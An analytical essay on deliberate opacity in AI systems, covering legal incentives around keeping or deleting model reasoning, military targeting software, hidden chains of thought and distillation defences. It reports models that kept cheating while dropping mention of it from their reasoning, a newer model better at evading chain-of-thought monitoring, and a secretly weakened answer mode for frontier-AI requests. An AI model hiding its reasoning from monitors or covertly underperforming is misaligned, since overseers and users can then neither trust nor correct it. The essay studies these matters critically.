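Monitoring is the cheapest choice here because it makes an incident five times less likely, while the records only double the chance of proof. In general, leaving aside the cost of monitoring itself, a developer reduces its expected damages by keeping and monitoring the reasoning if

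chance of an incident with monitoring × chance of proof with records < chance of an incident without monitoring × chance of proof without records.

Keeping the reasoning without reading it is the dangerous option for a developer, because the records give it no protection and a claimant can show that the warning was on its own servers. The developer could start monitoring the reasoning or stop keeping the text. If monitoring worked badly, for example because the models had learned to keep suspicious plans out of their written reasoning, the legal case for no longer keeping the text would become stronger. If a court presumed fault whenever a developer had no records, and the chance of proof without records rose to 90%, keeping nothing would cost $9m and be the worst choice.

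Deleting the reasoning text is risky once something has gone wrong, since American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. A developer could set a short deletion period in advance, or use a model that does more of its reasoning in internal numerical states, which leaves less text to delete or hand over. The second option would be the clearest way for legal worries to favour latent reasoning. The legal motive would be hard to detect, because the developer could truthfully say that the new design was faster or more capable.

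None of the cases from Loomis to Hugging Face shows a developer making a model less readable in order to leave less evidence. Northpointe and Cybergenetics withheld methods they had and understood. California accuses OpenAI of poor monitoring and of withholding records, but neither Boone nor Smalley reports a claim that OpenAI made its models less readable for this purpose. A court would need more specific evidence to establish such a claim, such as a memo in which lawyers recommend a less readable design, or a change in how long the company keeps its records that coincides with a legal threat and has no technical explanation.

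### Insurance

Insurance can raise or lower the cost of opacity, depending on who pays for a model's mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A firm whose policy contains such an exclusion must pay the excluded claims itself or buy separate insurance. It can no longer rely on a general policy, priced for the average risk, to cover risks it has chosen not to investigate. This removes one of the incentives to remain ignorant that Bajtelsmit and Thistle identified.

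A blanket exclusion, however, treats a firm that monitors its model the same as one that does not, so it does not reward readability. An insurer would create a better incentive by offering cover, or a lower price, to firms that keep records of their models' reasoning and let an inspector read them. Insurers also have a reason besides opacity to exclude AI, since one fault in a model used by thousands of businesses could lead to thousands of claims at once. An insurer might refuse that risk even if it understood the model perfectly.

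### Cases that leave no record

Courts hear only the disputes that someone noticed and could afford to pursue. Loomis knew about his COMPAS scores because they were in his sentencing report. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects may never learn that the tool exists. Hardly any of UnitedHealth's patients appealed, according to the lawsuit, so almost none of the denials reached a court or tribunal. Opacity is least likely to appear in the records when it works well, so the records probably understate how common it is.

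Court cases are also biased in the other direction, because lawyers and attorneys general choose cases they think they can win, and those tend to involve the worst conduct or the most embarrassing documents. A firm that explained its decisions when asked, and settled a complaint with an apology, would not appear in the case law. The share of firms in court that withheld explanations therefore can't be used to estimate the share among firms in general.

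The Hugging Face incident became public because the victim was a technology company that detected the intrusion and reported it. OpenAI has reportedly acknowledged other losses of control, which may have been trivial, or some may have been serious without any victim noticing. Random inspections would reveal more than lawsuits about how often firms do not disclose such incidents, but inspectors need the legal authority to investigate. New York's hiring law, as Wright and colleagues describe it, gave the city's agency no power to investigate on its own initiative.

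## Military and security cases

Court records contain even less about armed forces than about companies, because a state can lawfully withhold evidence. Critics of military AI often conflate three claims about this secrecy: that armed forces hide their systems from outsiders, that they avoid explanations because an enemy could exploit them, and, most seriously, that commanders welcome systems nobody can read because they can then deny responsibility for the results. Each claim could be true without the others, and some are better supported than others.

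### What classification hides

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. In the United States, a 2009 executive order set three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) according to how much damage officials expect. A reader needs a clearance for the material's level and a work-related need to see it. The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or errors or to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly check whether officials obey without reading the material.

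Officials can also withhold information without classifying it. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework under which they can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The public does not know which models the framework covers or which "trusted partners" get early access to them. A presidential order in June had already allowed officials to classify the tests used to determine which models are covered, and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

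There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. But the large developers, which have the most to gain from gaming the review, were present, so fear of gaming cannot explain why the rest of the framework is secret from smaller developers and the public. It might justify hiding the exact thresholds. Even the large developers may not know those, since Nolan's source said the terms "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" had no clear definition.

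The Pentagon is just as reticent about autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before the military develops or fields them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to share anything about specific weapons in these reviews. Little had changed by the time DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

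The secrecy is not total. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that the government and its contractors now share more than ever about Maven, the main American targeting software, including video demonstrations. A demonstration shows what software can do, but not how often it is wrong. Secrecy can also hurt the military. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that an October 2026 Pentagon memo described outdated classification procedures as "endangering" the department's mission.

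### Explanations that reveal too much

An explanation can reveal information that the answer alone would not. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) found that some kinds of explanation reveal whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data, while other kinds reveal much less. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations can also help outsiders reconstruct the model with far fewer questions than they would need with answers alone.

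Explaining a model's reasoning can leak information about its training data or how it works. For a company, such a leak can expose private data or a trade secret. A military model may have learned from intercepted calls or informants' reports, so an enemy who found out that a record was in the training data might identify the source. An enemy who learned which signs the model looks for could stop showing them, as fraudsters can when they learn how a fraud detector works.

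Fear of leaks does not by itself justify withholding explanations from the people who use a system. An explanation can reveal secrets only to people who see it, and someone with full access to the model and its data learns few secrets from it. Armies also routinely trust their officers with secrets at least as damaging. The research supports giving detailed explanations to operators and cleared investigators, less detailed ones to contractors or allies, and perhaps only error rates to the public. The case is harder for a weapon that an enemy might capture, because the enemy would also get any explanations stored on board.

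### Lavender

The best-known account of officers relying on outputs they did not check is *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as a system that learned the characteristics of known militants and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be one. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

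According to these officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. From then on, officers did not have to examine why the software had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

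The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom its forces may attack, and said its rules require analysts to verify every target independently. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members based on known ones. The talk counts against the denial, although the speaker also said people made the decisions.

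Both sides therefore accept that software helped analysts identify targets and that people had the final say, but they disagree about how much those people checked. Six anonymous accounts, however consistent, cannot establish how common the 20-second checks were, and no independent investigator has confirmed the error rate.

The accounts also do not establish that officers *could not* check the outputs. According to them, the army did not require officers to look at the intelligence, which suggests that it was available. If a proper check took ten minutes, fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 names in a little over 15 days. Ten minutes may be far too little time for a decision to kill someone, but the estimate suggests that the pace of the war was more of an obstacle than the software. On that reading, the army accepted opacity in return for speed. The opacity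 would be deliberate if commanders also found it useful not to know the reasons, but the published accounts do not establish whether they did.

### Responsibility after a mistake

In public, commanders mostly place responsibility on people rather than on AI systems. If they wanted an unreadable system as an excuse, one would expect them to blame it when something went wrong. The Israeli military pointed to its analysts. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

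This position still leaves room for deniability. Whether an attack is a war crime often depends on what the attacker knew or intended, and an officer who saw only a recommendation and a high score can honestly claim to have believed the target was military. Commanders can also be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them, and opacity makes either harder to prove. Senior officers may be able to shift blame to whoever approved the recommendation, since the experiments on blame found that people readily hold a human responsible for acting on an AI's advice.

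The official standards don't specify how much the person who approves a strike has to understand. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of them. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase makes clear whether the human must be able to see why the software chose a target.

An American strike in Iran shows how hard it is to answer such questions from outside. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US military had used Maven to plan its attacks. As Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains,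 Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack. EconoTimes also summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much.

However, the fault seems to have been in the records rather than in opaque reasoning. Military files still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times report covered in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and reviewers who had only the outdated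 information had little reason to doubt it. An explanation of Maven's recommendation would probably have repeated the wrong label, though including the date the label was last checked might have prompted someone to check it again.

The Pentagon's silence after the strike is better documented than the software's role in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the pending investigation. More than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet* (2026). Lawmakers demanded them in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials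 planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. If that is true, the delay had a political motive, and concern about helping Iran would not explain it. But withholding an inquiry's findings is different from choosing a system whose reasoning nobody can read.

### Why armed forces want readable systems

A commander bears the risk of a system's mistakes, so opacity can endanger the side using the system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard reviews the footage before acting, the mistake does no harm. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon that is out of contact, nobody may be able to stop the attack. Because users do not know what causes such mistakes, they cannot keep the weapon out of situations where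 it makes them. Soldiers may also distrust an unpredictable system and use it poorly even when it is right.

Wood and Rebera think that people with good judgement, well-trained intuition and a minimum of knowledge about an opaque system can use it responsibly. That may be true, but judgement takes time, and an officer who has 20 seconds for each target cannot use much of it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that AI leaves people less time to intervene in targeting, so human approval may not ensure control.

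In 2017 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI, which sought models that were easier to explain without being much less accurate. Gunning and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse. The programme is good evidence that the Pentagon saw a military use for explanations, but weaker evidence that commanders will insist on them, because DARPA funds many ideas that the armed forces never adopt.

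Official policy also favours some readability. In 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. The principle does not require an explanation of each decision, and "relevant personnel" does not include the public.

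The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies these principles to weapons. Emerging Technology Observatory's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* quotes its requirements that trained operators can readily understand the controls and that the system gives "transparent feedback on system status". An operator could still know that a weapon was tracking a vehicle without knowing why it had picked that vehicle. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon would have to change to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike, which suggests that the directive may not cover tools like Maven when they only recommend targets.

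The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 requirements may no longer be the latest. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgement.

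The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable but does not mention traceability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. A commander could meet that standard by watching what a system does, without learning why it does it. The omission does not repeal the traceable principle, but it gives the officials who rewrite the directive less reason to strengthen it.

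An army can follow these rules and still keep secrets, because it may want its own officers, but no one else, to be able to read a system's reasoning. Evidence that armed forces want readable systems therefore weakens the claim that they prefer opacity for its own sake, but not the claim that they hide mistakes from the public.

### How little outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from anonymous officers, leaks, and documents that governments chose to release. Officers with a grievance are more likely to talk, which may make the public record look worse than ordinary practice, but the record also omits wrongly chosen targets that no journalist identifies. The new American rules will be only partly public because the White House memorandum provides for a classified annex.

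An inspector with a security clearance could find out whether officers were able to see a system's reasons and how long they spent reviewing them, then publish the findings without revealing to an enemy how the system works. Such an inspection would be the military equivalent of a protective order in a criminal trial, and refusing it would be just as suspicious as refusing to disclose evidence under such an order.

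Some governments may also be vague about AI policy on purpose. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that middle powers such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain from uncertainty about AI. A country that delays choosing between American and Chinese rules and suppliers keeps access to both. Because the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities, a country that both trust can also gain influence by offering to audit or certify systems. It would benefit from the opacity of other countries' AI while making its own institutions more transparent.

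This ambiguity is about policy, and a government could refuse to commit to either side's rules while insisting that every system it buys be readable. It is also hard to prove that the ambiguity is deliberate, because a government that puts off a decision may be keeping its options open, or its ministries may simply disagree. Telling the two apart would take internal documents or officials willing to describe the delay as a strategy, and such evidence is as scarce in diplomacy as in war.

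## Why AI developers hide their models' chains of thought

On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it announced that users would not see what the model wrote before it answered. OpenAI could have shown them this text with almost no extra effort, because the model had already written it. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included the announcement in a short passage headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought", which also listed the company's reasons, and few cases of deliberate opacity are as well documented.

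### What OpenAI said in 2024

OpenAI said it decided to hide the chain of thought after weighing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It explained only the last in detail. It said a hidden chain of thought might let the company "read the mind" of the model and look, for example, for signs that it was manipulating the user. This would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI would not train it to make its chain of thought follow company policies or please users. The chain of thought could therefore contain things that OpenAI would not accept in an answer and did not want users to see.

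In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison was unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning, but OpenAI's later conduct supports his interpretation. Competitive advantage is also the least flattering reason OpenAI listed, so it probably did matter, though the list doesn't show how much.

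The "user experience" reason also has some merit. Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that the reasoning some models display can be long and confusing, which is a fair reason to keep it apart from the answer. But an app could hide the text until someone clicks on it, so user experience justifies showing a summary first, not refusing the original to a person who asks for it.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer and showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning. In the same announcement, OpenAI also published o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems, so it was willing to let outsiders read examples it had picked.

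### DeepSeek's open reasoning and the return to summaries

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed users its full chain of thought. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay published later that year, describes this as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western developers to show their models' reasoning too. They showed only part of it, and only for a short time.

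| Date | Model | What users could read |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | A summary in ChatGPT, and nothing through the API |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | The full reasoning |
| February 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | A more detailed summary |
| February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full reasoning |
| May 2025 | Anthropic Claude 4 | A summary of longer reasoning |
| May 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 | A summary, where developers had been able to read the raw text |
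| November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | A summary |

OpenAI can send a model's reasoning in encrypted form to customers whose software uses the model through its API (application programming interface). A task often takes several requests, and the model works better if it can return to its earlier reasoning. The customer's software therefore stores the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with the next request, but only OpenAI can decrypt it.

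DeepSeek had less to lose by showing its model's reasoning than developers that keep their weights secret. It had published R1's weights, so anyone could run the model on their own computers and read all its reasoning, and hiding the text in DeepSeek's own app would have protected very little. Ronacher, writing in August 2026, notes that models with published weights still reveal their reasoning, while users of other models mostly have to accept that they can't see it.

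### What a copier gains from the full text

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the responses and trains another model (the student) to predict them word by word. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026). Some also do it with other companies' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had been distilling from OpenAI, which OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about in court.

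Developers object to distillation when a competitor does it without permission. The policy researcher Helen Toner told US senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat this as a breach of their terms of service (Toner, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which mainly targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek and, later, Moonshot also tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. Much of the alleged copying therefore did not depend on the chain of thought.

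A model's full reasoning is more useful to someone trying to copy the model than a summary or an answer. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to notice its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one was failing. A final answer shows little of this, and a summary tends to leave out the failed attempts. The full text includes all of it, and a student model that learns by predicting the next word can learn from every line. The copier gets part of the benefit of the original model's expensive training without repeating it.

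Both companies have compared training a student model on full reasoning with training one on summaries. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report, a student that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a similar comparison. The most detailed account is in Japanese, in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two initially identical students, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries that users see. It gave both a little reinforcement learning, then tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks,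 SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, the latter of which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

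These scores are for students that could output up to about 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When OpenAI limited them to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the order on ExploitBench reversed, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the one trained on full reasoning scoring 13.6%. This may be because the student trained on full reasoning had learned to think at length and ran out of tokens.

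OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning limits how much ability a copier can transfer. The table supports this, but it also shows that further training can partly make up for having only a summary. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with the full reasoning started with nearly nine times the score of the student with summaries but finished only about 25% ahead. On ExploitBench, its lead grew from 6.4 points to 9.8 but shrank as a proportion of the scores.

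A determined copier would probably do more than a little extra training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that after such training, data that is easy to get from current APIs can improve a model's reasoning as much as the full hidden text. Both results can be right, since they may come from different tasks and amounts of training. If Javaheri and colleagues' finding holds for the strongest models, hiding the full text makes copying slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

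### Defences, and what they are for

Concealment has been imperfect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an organised effort that began in July 2026 to extract reasoning the company had meant to protect.

OpenAI's tests suggest that its defences have since become much stronger. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning about earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards it had at its release in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current prompt, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using six AI models as attackers and giving them only the information that an outside user has. Real copiers may be more inventive. The model and its safeguards also changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

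Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The estimate is based on real use of Claude, not a test, but Anthropic can count only the copying it detects.

Both companies now justify these defences mainly on safety grounds. A model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers, and a copy may accept dangerous requests that the original would refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the same reason in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*. The reason is serious, and OpenAI chose cybersecurity tests that bear directly on it. But a company that cared only about its market share would also hide this text and ban these accounts.

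Anthropic reports that its defences against copying meant turning away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens and giving up what it called meaningful revenue. It added that the industry's incentives often discourage such defences, because they are expensive and copiers are paying customers. However, a copier that pays for tokens today may sell a cheaper rival product next year, so refusing the sale can also make commercial sense.

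OpenAI's terms of use are better evidence of a commercial motive. Since 20 November they have forbidden customers to use its models or their output to create training data for, or to grade, a model meant to replace its own. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the ban depends on what the new model is for, so it applies even to a competitor with excellent safeguards. Outsiders have also questioned the timing of the companies' disclosures. In TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the political scientist Austin Horng-En Wang suggests that the distillation campaigns may have been publicised partly to build a case against selling more chips to Chinese companies.

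To prevent copying, OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought from all users, because it has no reliable way to tell in advance which of them would copy the text. Hiding it from ordinary customers is a side effect that OpenAI accepts, since it would lose nothing to competitors if it could show the reasoning to honest customers alone. OpenAI also does not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, and it would have that reason to hide the text even if it had no competitors.

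### Whether hiding the reasoning keeps it honest

OpenAI's monitoring argument would justify some secrecy even if nobody copied models. If a developer penalises unpleasant passages during training, the model may learn to leave them out while continuing the behaviour they describe, and monitors would miss it. In experiments OpenAI published in 2025, a model penalised for writing about cheating often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The company advised other developers not to train chains of thought to sound nice.

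A developer that shows users its model's raw reasoning will receive complaints about rude, biased or alarming passages, and an easy way to stop the complaints is to train the model not to write them. Hiding the reasoning prevents the complaints and removes the temptation to train the model this way.

A developer can show a model's reasoning without training on it. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It displayed the model's full reasoning and said it had not given that text its usual character training, which was why the reasoning sounded more detached than Claude's answers. A developer worried about offensive passages could also filter the copy that users see and leave the original unchanged. Summaries already allow this, since a developer can make the summary polite without changing the chain of thought.

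Defenders of OpenAI's decision can answer that a company under pressure might break its promise not to train on the reasoning after the first scandal over a published passage. This is plausible, but some users would push against such training. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* expects companies that use the models to prefer "bad-sounding but true" reasoning to pleasant, false reasoning. These companies need to find mistakes, and polite reasoning that conceals one is useless to them.

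Even when developers hide chains of thought from customers, their lawyers have a reason to want the text to be presentable. A court can demand it, as the lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in have shown. Hiding the text also keeps it from millions of users who might notice odd reasoning that nobody thought to look for, whereas a developer's automated monitor mostly finds the kinds of misbehaviour it was set up to detect.

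OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning from users since 2024. Even so, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hiding the reasoning is evidently not enough to keep it easy to monitor. It may still have helped, because the reasoning might have become less informative even faster if OpenAI had displayed it. To find out, a developer would have to compare two models that differed only in whether users could read their reasoning.

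The argument is a good reason to leave the chain of thought untouched and a weaker reason to hide it from the public. It is hardly a reason to withhold the text from an outside auditor, because an auditor would not object to its tone.

### What users lose

The most immediate effect of hiding a model's full reasoning is that users find it harder to debug errors. A user who gets an inaccurate summary of a contract wants to know whether the model misread a clause, misunderstood the request or made up a fact. The full reasoning often shows which. The LessWrong commenter suggests that people like R1's visible reasoning because it helps them spot when the model has misunderstood their instructions. A summary of the reasoning may omit the sentence where the misunderstanding began, and the user cannot tell that it's missing.

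Debugging matters more when the model acts on its own. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, accepts that the chain of thought is not fully reliable but argues that it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. A company whose agent is about to delete the wrong database would like to see the plan before the deletion, and it may not be able to wait for the developer's monitors to detect the problem. Those monitors may not be designed to detect such a mistake, because an agent that misunderstands one customer's filing system is not necessarily misbehaving in a way that matters to the developer.

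When developers hide a model's chain of thought, auditors lose a way to check how the system behaves after its release. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* says outsiders have no tool to measure how faithful a summary is to the full chain of thought, let alone how faithful the chain of thought is to what the model actually computes. An auditor who sees only the summary has to trust the developer that it is faithful before starting to examine whether the chain of thought is. The essay proposes giving the full reasoning to companies that use AI in critical applications, and giving safety researchers enough of it to test their methods.

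Customers also pay for text they cannot see. When o1 appeared, Willison noted that OpenAI billed API users for its hidden reasoning tokens at the same rate as the answer and suggested allowing around 25,000 of them for a demanding prompt. A customer who pays for 25,000 tokens cannot tell whether the problem required them or the model used 20,000 of them on a misreading of the question. The customer can still choose a supplier by comparing the total price and the quality of the answers across models, but that comparison is not enough to improve a prompt that wastes money.

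Defences against copying also create problems for developers. With OpenAI's newest models, if a developer's software changes an earlier part of a conversation, such as by shortening it to save money, the service discards the reasoning that came after the change. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to a conversation, and it offers its own tool for shortening one without losing the later reasoning. Anthropic has also asked some developers to change their software. It says its filters wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, but it charges for the requests they block. OpenAI's November post gave no comparable error rate, according to 日本時事新聞.

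### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and planned to conceal that a model was giving a worse answer than it could. It had just released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a paragraph in the 319-page card disclosed that Fable would give less effective help when it detected requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The card described the restriction as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

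Fable already had visible restrictions. When a request raised concerns about cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful model answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic was therefore already using a transparent alternative in the same product, so this case meets the tests for deliberate opacity more clearly than most.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the restriction "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for anyone else who tried to do the same. The next day Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the restriction visible. It would now send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify users each time. API users would receive a reason for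 the refusal.

Anthropic's explanation for making its safeguard invisible, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, resembles the case for keeping a fraud detector's rules secret. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner and with very few false alarms. The company decided that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the visible version.

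A wrongly flagged user would have been worse off with a secret restriction than with a visible one. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it or conclude that the approach does not work. The model's full reasoning might have revealed the restriction, though an intervention need not leave a trace in the text.

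The critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed that the restriction existed, though it hid each use of it. Another company might learn from the episode to omit the disclosure, and its users would find it very hard to tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary weakness of the model.

### The "black box" as an excuse

Developers also say, often and truthfully, that they do not fully understand their own models. Critics suspect that this admission has become convenient. Salvaggio argues in *The Black Box Myth* (2025) that talk of a black box makes AI seem more mysterious than it is and distracts from decisions that companies could explain today. Without decoding a neural network, companies know what instructions they give a model before the user types anything, what data they trained it on and how they alter text on its way in or out.

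The sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related argument in a 2026 talk, described in *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*. She said the industry seems to deliberately blur the line between what nobody can know about AI and what companies know but withhold, such as unpublished research, safety test results and internal monitoring logs. There is also much that companies don't know but could find out if they devoted enough money and attention to it. If companies present all of this as unknowable, the public may stop asking about it.

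Salvaggio concedes that understanding models is technically difficult, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was right to say that developers do not understand how their models work inside. But he oversimplifies the models when he writes that whatever is most common in the data is most common in the output. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to favour correct answers that were rare in the data.

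Amodei's remark doesn't sound like an excuse either. He called the lack of understanding unprecedented in the history of technology, said people were right to be concerned and urged more work on interpretability. A company making excuses would more likely play the problem down. Nelson's claim that the distinction is blurred on purpose is harder to establish than the distinction itself, because a spokesperson who blurs it may be evading a question or may not understand it.

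The distinction between reasoning that nobody understands and reasoning that a developer withholds is useful, and hidden chains of thought are withheld. A developer can truthfully say that nobody fully understands why its model gave a particular answer and still have thousands of words the model wrote while working toward it. Those words may be incomplete, and publishing them would not explain what the weights compute. But the developer can read them, and users cannot because the developer decided to withhold the text.

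## GPT-6 Astra and the adoption of monitoring and interpretability

A developer that hides a model's chain of thought from customers can still read it, but loses that advantage if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also announced that it was using significant computing power to monitor all of its customers' use of Astra with tools. This suggests that OpenAI wants to know something about its model's reasoning, though it might still accept less readable reasoning in exchange for a better or cheaper model.

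### The 2025 warning

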